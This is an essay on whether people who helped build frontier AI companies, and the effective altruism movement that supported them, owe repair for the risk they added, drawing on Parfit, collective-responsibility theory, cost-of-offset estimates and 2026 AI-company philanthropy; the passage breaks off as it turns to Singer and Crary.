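### The dispute over "capabilities offsetting"

In 2026, people concerned about AI safety argued about these questions on an online forum. One had drafted a pledge for safety staff at AI companies to promise not to work on making models more capable. Someone else suggested that employees could instead donate part of their pay to safety causes to make up for their effect on capabilities, and asked how much would be enough. In reply, one person guessed about 100% on average, with large differences between people.

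Several others disliked the whole idea of offsetting harm with donations. One said that this economic reasoning lets people escape moral obligations, and asked what would happen if courts let people offset murders. The person who had suggested the donations replied that few people think working on AI is as bad as murder, and that governments already charge companies for harms such as noise and pollution. Another critic said nothing could offset creating something that ends the world.

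Philosophers have had the same worry about offsetting in general. In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, Alexander asks whether Bill Gates could destroy cities for fun if he built better ones elsewhere. He quotes two replies from Amanda Askell. The first is that the worse an act is, the less likely it is that committing and offsetting it is the best option. The second is that if people often did wrong and offset it afterwards, the norms that protect everyone would weaken.

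Askell and her co-authors later turned the worry into a proof. It assumes that a person can make at least one wrong act permissible by helping people other than its victims, that some acts are too bad for this ever to work, and that a tiny difference in seriousness can't separate the two groups. It also assumes that seriousness forms a consistent order without large gaps. These assumptions conflict when applied to a hypothetical row of AI projects. The first project has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, each one after it is very slightly more dangerous, and the last is certain to kill everyone. If a donation can offset the first, some larger donation must be able to offset the second, and so on to the last, which is absurd. They find all the other assumptions more plausible than the first, so they conclude that nobody can make a wrong act permissible in this way.

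Their proof covers only offsets that help different people, so it doesn't settle the matter for a danger that threatens everybody. In that case, offsetting is also limited by how much other danger there is to remove. Suppose all other sources of danger add up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who adds a hundredth of a percentage point has plenty of other danger to remove, but someone who adds 20 points can't offset that at any price, because there isn't enough. The critic is therefore right about an act that would almost certainly end the world, but the objection is much weaker against one engineer who raised the risk slightly.

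A different objection seems more damaging to the proposal. If people were wrong to join an AI company to make it safer, they are probably also wrong to donate to organisations that share their outlook. One participant in the dispute recommended funding groups that guard against the harm the donor might have done. For the former employee, who thought a careful company should stay in the lead, that could mean funding researchers who doubt that view or groups that want all the companies to slow down.

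### Stopping first

Someone who is still harming another person should stop before offering compensation. Barry and Cullity make a similar point about people who burn fuel for fun. These people can emit and offset, or emit and give to a better charity, but they can also have fun some other way and give the money away. Even if offsetting is better than giving to charity after emitting, they still have to explain why they needed to emit at all.

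An engineer may answer that her job pays for her donations. That does make her different from the holidaymaker, who could donate just as much without flying. John and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, and doubt that they count as offsetting rather than choosing the lesser evil. Her work and gifts together must then remove more danger than they add, which is the same test that applies to someone who goes back to a frontier company to earn money for safety research.

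The pay also makes it harder for her to judge this fairly. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes applying for a safety job at Google DeepMind and promising friends that he would give away whatever it paid beyond a less lucrative job. He hadn't thought money was affecting his judgement, but he almost immediately became much less interested in the position. This is only one person's experience, and he meant the promise as a protection against bad incentives, not as repair. But it suggests a useful test for anyone who says she is staying in order to give, which is whether she would still want to stay after making a similar promise. A participant in the dispute over offsetting wanted a harsher version, in which employees give everything above about $100,000 to an ineffective charity, because people who fund causes they love still have a reason to keep earning.

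People can stop making models more powerful without resigning. The drafter of the pledge for safety staff said he had roughly followed its limits during five years at OpenAI. Opponents of resignation argue that a replacement will probably be less worried about the risks, so the company will become less careful. Others answer that people can do more from outside, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI. Which is right depends a great deal on the person and the company, but this is a disagreement about where to work, and it gives nobody a reason to keep making models more powerful.

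One employee who stops advancing AI may change little if a colleague takes over the work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* therefore proposes a conditional promise. Each signatory would agree to stop advancing AI for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees at every frontier company had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or turn up and work only on safety. The plan begins with a survey of whether staff would sign any version of it.

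### Repair without money

Stopping and paying may not be enough for repair. Walker (2014), in *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations*, argues that reparation must express that a wrong took place, that the person making amends is responsible for the wrong or for repairing it, and that the victim deserves this as a matter of justice. Otherwise, the same payment could be charity. Her examples are far graver than anything the former employee did, but they show that victims care about the difference. In 1995 Japan set up a fund for women whom its army had enslaved in military brothels during the Second World War. Many survivors refused the money, partly because much of it came from private donors and partly because they thought no official apology had fully accepted blame.

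The United States did better by the Japanese Americans it had interned during the same war. Congress held hearings and published a report on the injustice, and each survivor received $20,000 and a letter of apology from the president. The United Nations' list of forms of reparation includes compensation, public apology, telling the truth about what happened, and guarantees that it won't happen again. According to recent work that Walker describes, compensation is never enough by itself and isn't always necessary.

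Unlike the doctor, a contributor has her own part in the danger to acknowledge. She would do this by saying publicly what she worked on, what she knew about the danger, and which of her reasons now look wrong. If she gave $10 million to AI safety and described it as generosity, the people she had endangered would be safer, but she still wouldn't have told them why she endangered them. She also can't pay someone else to explain that for her.

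Ngo wants people to have honest public conversations about what happened and to consider who takes part in them when deciding whom to fund or work for. He criticises Christiano for not publicly disagreeing with OpenAI while he worked there, since other people could then treat his reputation as support for the company's plans. Ngo also criticises himself for once downvoting a post that criticised the safety community's attitude to AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He discovered the vote recently and says he is horrified by it.

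Testimony can also reduce the risk. A former employee can tell legislators how her company tested its models, what its managers did when safety concerns delayed a launch, and whether her colleagues would prefer all the companies to stop. Some elected officials have apparently noticed how rarely staff say they would prefer that. Sceptics reply that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, already gives such warnings, and that a few more people speaking out won't change much while company leaders stay silent. The former employee might do more good by changing career, perhaps to work for a regulator or an independent group that tests models. That work would also be a way for her to repair what she did.

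None of this guarantees that anyone will be safer, since her research grants could fail and legislators could ignore her. If she owes people a real reduction in their risk, she will still owe it after an honest failure, just as a driver who dents a car still has to pay the owner if the cheque he posted never arrives. But nobody could fairly accuse her of ignoring the debt, and the people she endangered would at least know the truth about what she did.

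## How responsibility divides among many contributors and a movement

If the former employee owes people a reduction in their risk, she needs to know how large a reduction. She was one of thousands of engineers, and executives, investors and customers also helped create the models. She could count the danger that exists only because she took the job, or she could estimate the danger that everyone created together and take a share of it. These two methods can give very different answers.

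### Counting differences and counting shares

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that dividing the total benefit equally among the contributors is a bad way to decide what to do. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise a lift and save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people by herself. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is twenty miners, so she seems to do more good there than by saving the ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners without her, so the ten would die and her help at the mine would save no one extra.

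In a second case, only four people are available, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners saved would be twenty-five, so if she counts shares, she goes elsewhere and the miners die. Parfit concludes that people should compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. She should therefore skip the mine in the first case and go to it in the second.

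Parfit treats harm in the same way, so on this method the former employee harmed nobody if her replacement would have done the same work. The comparison is rarely that simple, because it also depends on what the runner-up for her job does instead. Suppose she speeds AI up by ten days, and he would have sped it up by nine in her job. If he becomes a teacher, she has added one day. If he takes a job at a rival company that would otherwise have stayed empty, and adds nine days there, she has added ten.

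The differences people make individually needn't add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post that defends Parfit's view, gives the example of a debate with three judges, two of whom vote for the winner. Either of those judges could have changed the result, and so could the winner, so three people each made the whole difference to a single victory. In one of Parfit's own cases, two people shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made any difference. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so he argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The set includes only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes an uninvolved third person, even though the man would also have lived if that person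 and both killers had all acted differently.

By this rule, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic can't excuse themselves by pointing to the others if any one of their chatbots would have started the race. The rule works less well for engineers, because a company may hire more than it needs, and then there is no single smallest group that would have been enough. In the same way, if five people stand on a platform that needs only four, any four of them would be enough.

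Parfit was mainly asking what people should do, though, and the former employee needs to work out what share of the repair they owe. Suppose four people push a parked van into a canal, and they couldn't have done it with three. Each person's push made the difference, but together they owe the owner one van, not four. The natural split is a quarter each, and the rescue cases don't count against it, because nobody is still deciding whether to push. If a fifth person had been standing by to replace anyone who dropped out, the four would still owe the van. But if another group would have pushed it in a week later, the owner lost only a week's use of it.

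So it makes sense to use both methods. We can count differences to measure how much danger the contributors together added, compared with a world where none of them did the work, and count shares to divide responsibility for that danger among them. On this view, an engineer still bears her share even if a colleague would have replaced her, but the total is smaller if powerful AI would have arrived only a few weeks later without any of them. A strict defender of counting differences will reply that someone who changed nothing has nothing to repair. That is consistent, but it also implies that neither killer owes the man's family anything, because neither made a difference given what the other did.

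### Larger and smaller contributions

Equal shares would be unfair if one of the four did most of the pushing. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman argues that people should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing helped to cause it. The law of civil wrongs instead makes a defendant liable for the whole loss or none of it. If all four pushed the van equally hard and three have fled, the legal rule can make the fourth pay for the whole van, while under Kaiserman's rule the owner recovers only a quarter of its value. The legal rule seems better in the van case, but it is much harder to accept for AI, where one engineer would have to pay the shares of thousands of contributors who never will.

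Kaiserman's rule requires causes to come in degrees, which philosophers dispute. They have argued about this most in the ethics of war, where some hold that civilians who vote for an unjust war or make its weapons contribute too little to be legitimate targets. *Causal contribution in war* objects that people who hold this view have no theory of how to measure a contribution's size, and tries to supply one. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, questions whether causes come in degrees at all. Shares also depend on luck. If ten more people had helped push the van, each of the original four would owe less for pushing just as hard. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, calls this "proportionality luck". An engineer's share of the danger similarly shrinks whenever a rival company hires many more people, even though this makes nobody safer.

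Fault matters as well as causation, and Tadros separates the two with a case in *Causation, Culpability and Liability*. Veronica and Wilma each write to Kev, a hit man, telling him to shoot Dan at noon. Wilma's letter gets lost in the post, so Kev acts on Veronica's, though he would have acted on Wilma's in the same way. When Kev finds Dan, both women are standing nearby, and so is Irene, who is uninvolved. Tadros asks how much harm Dan may force each of them to bear to save his life. He argues that causing a threat and being at fault count separately. If so, Veronica must bear more than Wilma, who is equally at fault but caused nothing, and Wilma must bear more than Irene. He thinks even Irene has a duty to step in if it would harm her only slightly, and that Dan wouldn't wrong her by making her do it.

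Tadros explains this through duties. Dan may make Veronica stop Kev because she has an enforceable duty to stop him, much as a court may make someone pay for an injury because she already owes the money. This makes his argument relevant to repair, although nobody proposes to force the former employee to do anything. The doctor is in Irene's position, and the former employee is closer to Veronica's, though she never wanted anyone to die. The runner-up, who knew the dangers and applied for the job but didn't get it, is closest to Wilma. He may have as much to be ashamed of as the former employee, but he has nothing to repair.

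Now suppose that Wilma's letter did arrive, but Kev opened Veronica's first. Veronica no longer made a difference, because Kev would have come for Dan anyway. She still can't use Wilma's letter as an excuse not to help, or offer to do only half of what it takes to stop him. In later work, Tadros mostly doubts that the size of a person's causal contribution matters much to what she must bear. His doubt seems right when a danger is immediate and one person can stop it. But the former employee can't stop an AI catastrophe by herself, and many other people could pay too, so a share is a more reasonable measure of what she owes.

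### Two attempts to put a price on it

The amount a contributor owes can be written as

*D* = *s* × *C*

where *s* is her share of the added danger and *C* is what it would cost to cancel all of it. If the whole group's danger would cost $1 billion to cancel and her share is one in a thousand, she owes $1 million. People concerned about AI safety have tried at least twice to fill in numbers like these.

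An early estimate on an effective altruism forum used a 2017 figure from 80,000 Hours, that an extra $10 million could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or something comparably bad). At that rate, removing all of the risk would cost $1 billion. The estimate divided this among the world's 20,000 AI researchers and arrived at $45,000 for each researcher hired per year, but $1 billion divided by 20,000 is $50,000. The higher figure also fits the estimate's other suggestion of hiring one safety researcher, at $100,000 a year, for every two people making AI more powerful.

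The calculation has bigger problems than its arithmetic. Dividing $1 billion among the researchers gives each a one-time charge of $50,000, and nothing in the calculation makes it annual. The calculation also charges researchers for the entire risk, including any part that would exist without them, and leaves out executives and investors. And it assumes that the hundredth $10 million does as much good as the first. If each $10 million instead removed 1% of the remaining risk, spending $1 billion would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original risk, or about 37%. Removing 99% of the risk would cost about $4.6 billion.

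Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, asked how much a customer should give to safety charities for each $1 spent on a chatbot subscription. With single numbers from near the middle of his ranges, the calculation goes like this:

1. An extra $1 of revenue raises a company's value by about $7, which is typical for start-ups. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue.
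2. Companies raise and spend between 5% and 20% of their value. At 10%, the extra $7 leads to $0.70 of extra spending.
3. Dickens forecast that frontier AI companies would spend $66 billion in 2026, so the customer is responsible for about one part in 94 billion.
4. He assumed that AI safety groups were spending $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would cancel the companies' harm. That makes *C* somewhere between $300 million and $10 billion a year.
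5. If *C* is $2 billion, the customer owes about 2 cents.

Dickens put ranges into his model instead of single numbers, and got a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents, or $17 a month on a $20 subscription. A few extreme possibilities must account for most of the mean, because even with a multiple of 36 and the top of every other range he describes, the steps above give only $1.09.

*C* has the widest stated range of any input. Changing it from $300 million to $10 billion, with everything else fixed, raises the answer from a third of a cent to 11 cents. Dickens says he has no idea what the true figure is, and that money alone clearly couldn't make AI safe. He also seems to start from too low a figure for the field's spending. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) reports that her team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away more than $150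 million in 2025, mostly to bring people into work on AI risk. That is more than Dickens's upper figure for the whole field. If the right multiple is still 10 to 100, *C* is at least $1.5 billion and could be over $15 billion.

Another error has the opposite effect. Dickens based his forecast of $66 billion on the $63 billion that three companies had raised, assuming that they accounted for half of AI spending and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, which would lower the answer by about a fifth. Including what the companies spend from their own revenue, which Dickens left out, would lower it further.

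Parfit's argument about tiny chances favours asking a conscientious customer to pay for the mean estimate of the harm she has done, rather than the median. The median describes what she has probably done, which is very little harm. But Parfit counts ignoring tiny chances among the mistakes people make in moral mathematics. Suppose each of many parts in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day. If there were many reactors and their designers ignored every chance that small, there would soon be a disaster. Similarly, millions of customers are taking the same small chance with everyone's lives. Dickens decided to give $1 for every $1 he spends on his own subscription, partly because it is a round number.

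### What the former employee might owe

The former employee can use the same formula for each of her three years. The figures below are illustrations, chosen to show how much the answer varies under different reasonable assumptions.

| Assumptions | Share of each year's added danger | Cost of cancelling a year's danger | Debt for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000,000 | $300 million | $900 |
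| Middle | 1 in 20,000 | $2 billion | $300,000 |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | $15 billion | $45 million |

The low share applies to someone who counts only the difference she made and would have been replaced by someone nearly identical. The middle share assumes she was one of 20,000 equal contributors. The high share applies to a researcher who solved a problem that had held up the whole field. The highest debt is 50,000 times the lowest. The range of cost estimates accounts for a factor of 50 and the range of shares for a factor of 1,000, so the former employee would learn more about what she owes by finding out what her own work did than by refining the estimate of what safety costs.

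The debt can also be estimated in people's time. Several readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* discussed how many extra researchers making AI more powerful would cancel the good done by one extra safety researcher. Someone from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, guessed about 100 but didn't think 10 was a crazy answer. The early forum estimate implies two. If two is right, cancelling the former employee's three years of work would take 18 months of safety research, which would cost $150,000 at $100,000 a year. If 100 is right, it would take about 11 days and cost $3,000. These guesses leave out any danger that the safety research itself adds.

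Under the middle assumptions, she could settle her debt with 3% of her $10 million. She would then decide how to do good with the other $9.7 million on the same terms as the doctor. Under the high assumptions, all of her money would cover less than a quarter of what she owes. A founder who raised a company's first large investment might be in that position, even with a much bigger fortune.

The formula leaves out fault. Good motives and careful inquiry should lower an engineer's figure, but there is no obvious way to say by how much.

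### Can a movement owe anything?

Some critics blame effective altruism as a whole because people in or near the movement helped to found, fund and staff the AI companies. OpenAI can owe something in much the way a person can, because it makes decisions, carries them out and has money to pay with. Effective altruism, by contrast, has no official membership, votes or common bank account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes three kinds of harm that people might hold a group member responsible for: harm that other members caused, harm that the group itself caused, and harm that the group failed to prevent. Critics of the movement tend not to distinguish between them.

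Stephanie Collins thinks that only an agent can have a duty, and that a loose crowd isn't an agent. A state or a company is one because it has a way of making decisions. When it owes something, its members have what Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, calls membership duties. Citizens of a rich state, for instance, may have to help put right wrongs the state committed in the past. People in looser groups have only the duties that come from their own situations, but these can include a duty to get organised. According to a review of her book *Group Duties*, when no other group is better placed to help, unorganised people must respond to one another with the aim of providing that help or forming a group that can.

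Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be responsible together. Suppose passengers in a railway carriage see one man attacking another. None of them could stop him alone, but several could easily do it together, and nobody takes the lead. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* quotes Held's view that we would hold the passengers responsible for their "failure to act as a group". Her argument depends on it being obvious what they should do. If it isn't, she thinks they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

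A review published by the Carnegie Council summarises Miller's two models of shared responsibility. In a like-minded group, people share aims and an outlook and help one another act on them, like members of a mob, some of whom throw stones while others cheer. In a cooperative practice, people share the benefits of an arrangement and have a fair say in how it runs. Miller's example is a worker-owned firm whose members vote to keep using a polluting process. Those who voted against it still share the responsibility because they took part on fair terms and benefited.

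Critics have attacked both models. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's Models and their Applicability to Nations*, argues that the like-minded model works less well as groups get bigger, because what their members share becomes too vague to cause anything. *A Critique of David Miller’s Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* goes further, arguing that, strictly speaking, only individuals are ever responsible.

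Iris Marion Young avoided the problem of blame when she wrote about injustices that nobody in particular commits, such as the working conditions in factories that make cheap clothes. In her view, everyone whose ordinary actions help to keep such a system going, including shoppers, shares a responsibility to work together to change it. Those with more power over the system, or more privilege because of it, have more to do. Elizabeth Ashford similarly thinks that we can't fully understand a person's part in a structural harm by looking only at the effects of her own behaviour, even over a lifetime. *The collectivist critique of the EA movement* summarises Hilary Greaves's reply to arguments like this, which is that people can only decide what they themselves will do. That is true, but they can decide to organise.

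### Newcomers, dissenters and foundations

A student who joined an effective altruism group in 2024 because she wanted to buy malaria nets may have the same general outlook as someone who invested in Anthropic in 2021, but her outlook had no effect on the investment, which is Ulaş's point about large groups. She had no say in the investment and may have gained nothing from it, so the cooperative model doesn't apply to her either. She also differs from Held's passengers because she wasn't there when it happened, so she owes no repair. If she takes a job at Coefficient Giving, however, she will belong to an organisation that gave OpenAI $30 million. By Collins's reasoning, if that grant left the organisation owing repair, she should help it make that repair, just as a young citizen should help to put right what her country did before she was born.

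On Young's view, the student would have a responsibility if she now helps to keep the system going, for instance by encouraging friends to apply to AI companies. That responsibility is for what happens next, so it isn't a duty to make repair for what she did in 2021.

Some people in the movement objected at the time. *What just happened?* lists Scott Alexander's early criticism of OpenAI among the few notable public discussions of the subject before ChatGPT. Miller's example of the polluting firm may suggest that objectors still share the responsibility, but the workers who lost that vote had agreed to let a vote settle the matter, whereas the movement was never asked to vote on OpenAI. One participant in an online dispute pointed out that many people in AI safety had argued against talking publicly about how powerful AI could become, so it would be unfair to blame everyone equally for publicising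 it. Someone else compared the movement to the physicists of the 1930s, without whom there would have been no nuclear weapons. But most of those physicists had no part in building the bomb, and it would be strange to say that they all owed repair.

But a dissenter who kept quiet is harder to excuse. By Held's standard, people in the movement would share responsibility for failing to act together against the companies if it had been obvious that they should. It wasn't obvious in 2015, when sensible people disagreed about whether OpenAI would help. It was clearer that they should find a way to settle the question before large sums of money and many careers depended on the answer. Not doing so was a failure to organise, and the people with the most influence bear most of the responsibility for it.

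Responsibility is easiest to assign to foundations. Coefficient Giving can examine its past decisions, change its policies and pay, so it can owe repair even if everyone who worked on the OpenAI grant has left. The same is true of 80,000 Hours, which sent engineers to Anthropic. If it makes sense to say that the movement itself owes repair, what it owes is the total of what its organisations and particular people in it owe. An ordinary member who did nothing to speed up AI owes no part of that.

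### Must critics also credit the movement?

Bergal's article defended capacity-building, which means bringing people into a field through efforts such as student groups, courses and conferences. The article led to a dispute about how to judge the movement overall. One reader replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of capacity-building by people worried about extinction. If the companies are counted, the reader argued, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

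Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The benefits include a public record of having worried about the danger for a long time, for altruistic reasons, and being one of the few places people turn to for understanding AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up, though he also found it plausible that the net effect is negative. Another participant agreed that both sides should be counted, but doubted that a slower world would have used the extra time well, and thought people there would have faced the same dangers with less warning.

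Some evidence supports the credit side. *Building the field of AI safety* reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the growth to the surge of interest in language models, but argues that there would have been much less without deliberate recruitment. In a 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 60% of 329 people doing or likely to do important work on catastrophic risks named something the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter mentioned a university group. Bergal warns that the respondents came partly from the organisations in question and knew who was running the survey.

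The survey also shows how hard it is to separate credits from debits. Its respondents included staff at AI companies, and Bergal's success stories include people who now work on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether such a recruit is a credit or a debit depends on whether her work makes the models safer or mainly makes them easier to sell. We can't learn that by counting recruits or by asking people what influenced them.

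Habryka is right that critics who want to know whether the movement has done more good than harm have to count both. But a favourable total wouldn't settle what anyone owes. If one brother floods a neighbour's cellar and the other has spent years pumping it dry, the neighbour may be better off for having known the family, but the first brother still owes the neighbour for the flood. The former employee can't reduce what she owes by pointing to the work of safety researchers she never funded, taught or helped. For the same reason, a total showing that the movement had done great harm wouldn't increase what she owes.

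A foundation may have both contributed to the danger from AI and funded work to reduce it. Coefficient Giving could fairly count its safety grants against its grant to OpenAI, because they are meant to reduce the same danger to the same people. It would still have to show that the safety grants reduced the danger and went beyond what it would have had a duty to give anyway. Habryka thinks it is often possible to predict which projects will help. He distrusts projects that send people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, and prefers those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A funder trying to make up for helping to start an AI company would have particular reason to avoid the first kind.

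## What is owed out of wealth made from AI companies

On the middle assumptions, the former employee owes about $300,000 for her three years' work and can do as she likes with the other $9.7 million. But she may owe more if all the money came from shares in her old company. The beneficiary-pays principle is the view that those who gain from a wrong owe something to its victims, even if they did not commit it. Suppose the doctor is also rich, because he bought AI shares early. If the principle is true, both of them may owe something because of where their money came from, even though he did almost nothing to speed up AI.

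### Giving up a gain and repairing a harm

Suppose a bookkeeper steals $10,000 from a widow and gives it to his niece as a wedding present. As a result, the widow misses a mortgage payment and pays $3,000 in charges. The bookkeeper owes her $13,000 because he must repair the harm he did. If he has vanished, most people would think the niece should return the $10,000 once she learns where it came from. The niece doesn't owe the other $3,000, because she is only giving up what she gained and didn't cause the loss. If the bookkeeper had gambled away most of the money and given the niece only $2,000, she would owe $2,000.

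The best-known defence of the principle comes from the political philosopher Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007). People usually acquire obligations by doing something, such as making a promise or damaging someone's property. The niece did nothing of the kind, but Butt argues that she still owes something, because people who sincerely oppose injustice should also object to its lasting effects, and she can hardly do that while living on the proceeds.

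Critics reply that this argument would also apply to people who gained nothing. If the niece's duty comes from opposing injustice, her neighbour, who opposes it just as sincerely, should have to help the widow too. The defender needs to explain why having gained makes a difference. Butt accepts in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* (2014) that defenders have to persuade people who don't find the principle compelling and say which benefits create a duty.

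Some beneficiaries clearly don't owe the victim anything. When a spark from a barbecue burned down a shed, the woman next door got more sun on her vegetables, but it would be odd to charge her for it. Barry and Wiens (2014) argue that a beneficiary has a duty to the victim when keeping the benefit would sustain the wrongful harm. The niece meets this criterion because the widow is without the $10,000 as long as the niece keeps it. The neighbor doesn't, because putting her vegetables back in the shade would not make the shed owner any better off.

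This makes the principle difficult to apply to AI. The doctor's shares didn't belong to the people whom AI endangers, and his owning the shares doesn't make those people less safe. His money could buy them some protection, but so could anybody's. On Barry and Wiens's criterion, he probably owes nothing as a beneficiary. He might still owe something on Butt's view, which doesn't require the gain and the loss to be the same thing.

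### How much, and to whom

Even people who accept the principle disagree about how much a beneficiary should pay. If the niece had put the $10,000 into shares now worth $50,000, must she hand over the full $50,000? *The Double Ceiling on Unjust Enrichment* (2017) defends limiting recovery in the law of restitution to the claimant's loss or the defendant's gain, whichever is smaller. The niece could then keep most of the growth. Others think she should give up everything that came from the theft, with any surplus going to society.

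Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), point out that it is fairly simple to say what a beneficiary owes when she can return the thing to its owner, but much harder to say how much she owes, and to whom, when she can't. AI wealth is an extreme case because people already hold the gains, while most of the loss hasn't happened and may never happen.

The principle also applies only to gains that came from a wrong. Someone who contributes to a justified risk can owe repair, like the man who borrowed a car to drive an injured child to hospital, but someone who only benefits from that risk has no wrongful gain to give up. If Anthropic has treated everyone fairly, its shareholders owe nothing under this principle. If it has wronged people by putting them in danger without their consent, only part of its value came from doing so, because customers also pay for a useful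 product. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, an article on why beneficiaries might owe anything, sets aside what it means for a benefit to come from an injustice and uses only clear cases, but there may be no clear cases with AI.

A rough method is to compare what someone has with what they would have had without the wrong. Suppose the former employee's shares are worth $10 million, but would have been worth $7 million if the company had taken proper care. Then she owes the $3 million that came from the wrong, which is ten times what she owed for her own work. If the doctor's shares would also have been worth $7 million, he owes $3 million too. She then owes at most $300,000 more than he does, and no more than he does if her $3 million also counts towards the debt for her own work. Nobody knows what the shares would really have been worth if the company had been careful. They might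 have been worth almost nothing if customers had all gone to a faster rival.

So the principle could apply to people whom a duty based on contribution would miss, such as an investor who bought shares from another investor, or a receptionist who joined in 2025 and received stock. Under it, no one can owe more than they gained, which is a real limit for the receptionist but hardly one for a founder.

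A common objection is that these people invested their time or money under the existing rules, so it is unfair to tell them afterwards that they can't keep the reward. This is a good argument against confiscation but a weaker one against a moral duty, which leaves each of them to decide what to do. It is also weaker for some shareholders than for others. Goodin and Pasternak (2016) argue in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* that some people who couldn't have avoided a benefit are still not innocent, because they intended to profit from the wrong and acted on that intention. An investor who thought the AI race was reckless and bought shares in the company he expected to win it had that intention, unlike a nurse whose pension fund happens to hold AI shares.

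### The money

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, a day after pricing them at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at that price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The other 20% comes to about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion for each of the seven founders.

The company has also put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It matches shares that employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half of the staff take part.

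| Source of money | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders can revoke it, and can't sell some of their shares for up to a year |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending it |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
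| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220 billion | Its value depends on OpenAI's |

The Anthropic figures use the offering price. The figure for employees scales down an estimate the news site TechCrunch made when the shares traded at about $95. By 23 November the shares had fallen to $87.64. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, comes from AI Coachella Valley (2026), which put the foundation's stake at about 26% when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

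These sums are very large for the causes competing for them. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. The founders' pledge could cover seven years of cancelling the danger from AI, even at $15 billion a year, the highest figure used earlier. But in its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Employees may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no deadline for passing it on.

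Two early investors have already acted. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, a spokesperson told The New York Times (cited in Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Tallinn has funded AI safety work for years, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though he was rich from Skype before he invested in any AI company.

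### What the donors say it is for

Dario Amodei has come closest to describing the giving as an obligation. He announced the founders' pledge in a January essay about AI's risks and argued that people who get rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that his main worry was that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society". His argument resembles the beneficiary-pays principle, since the responsibility falls on people because of what they gained. But Amodei wasn't saying that the gain came from a wrong, and he had in mind the people AI leaves poorer rather than everyone whose life it puts at risk.

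The company's plans have a similar emphasis. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the new fund might address, perhaps through large donations to charities or direct payments to particular groups of people. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the founders think philanthropy should be part of how a company is run. Jared Kaplan remembers a car journey with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, on which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. That question is cause-neutral, and their answer could be the same whether or not they had worked on language models or become billionaires.

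None of these people called the money repair. Moskovitz and Tuna's reason comes closest, because someone who refuses to profit from a company seems to think that profiting would be wrong. But a person can also refuse a gain just to avoid looking greedy or to keep critics from questioning their motives. If repair requires saying what one did and why it was wrong, as Walker argues, then a gift without that admission isn't repair, however large it is.

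Some donors may think of their gifts as repair without saying so. A founder who publicly admitted that the company had wronged people would help anyone who wanted to sue it. Employees have less to lose, but one who believes that Anthropic makes AI safer has no reason to apologise for working there. Outsiders can't tell whether someone holds this belief sincerely or because it is convenient.

### Singer's hope and Crary's objection

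Peter Singer told Pollard that the new money was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Some of it may well be used for that. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work to follow.

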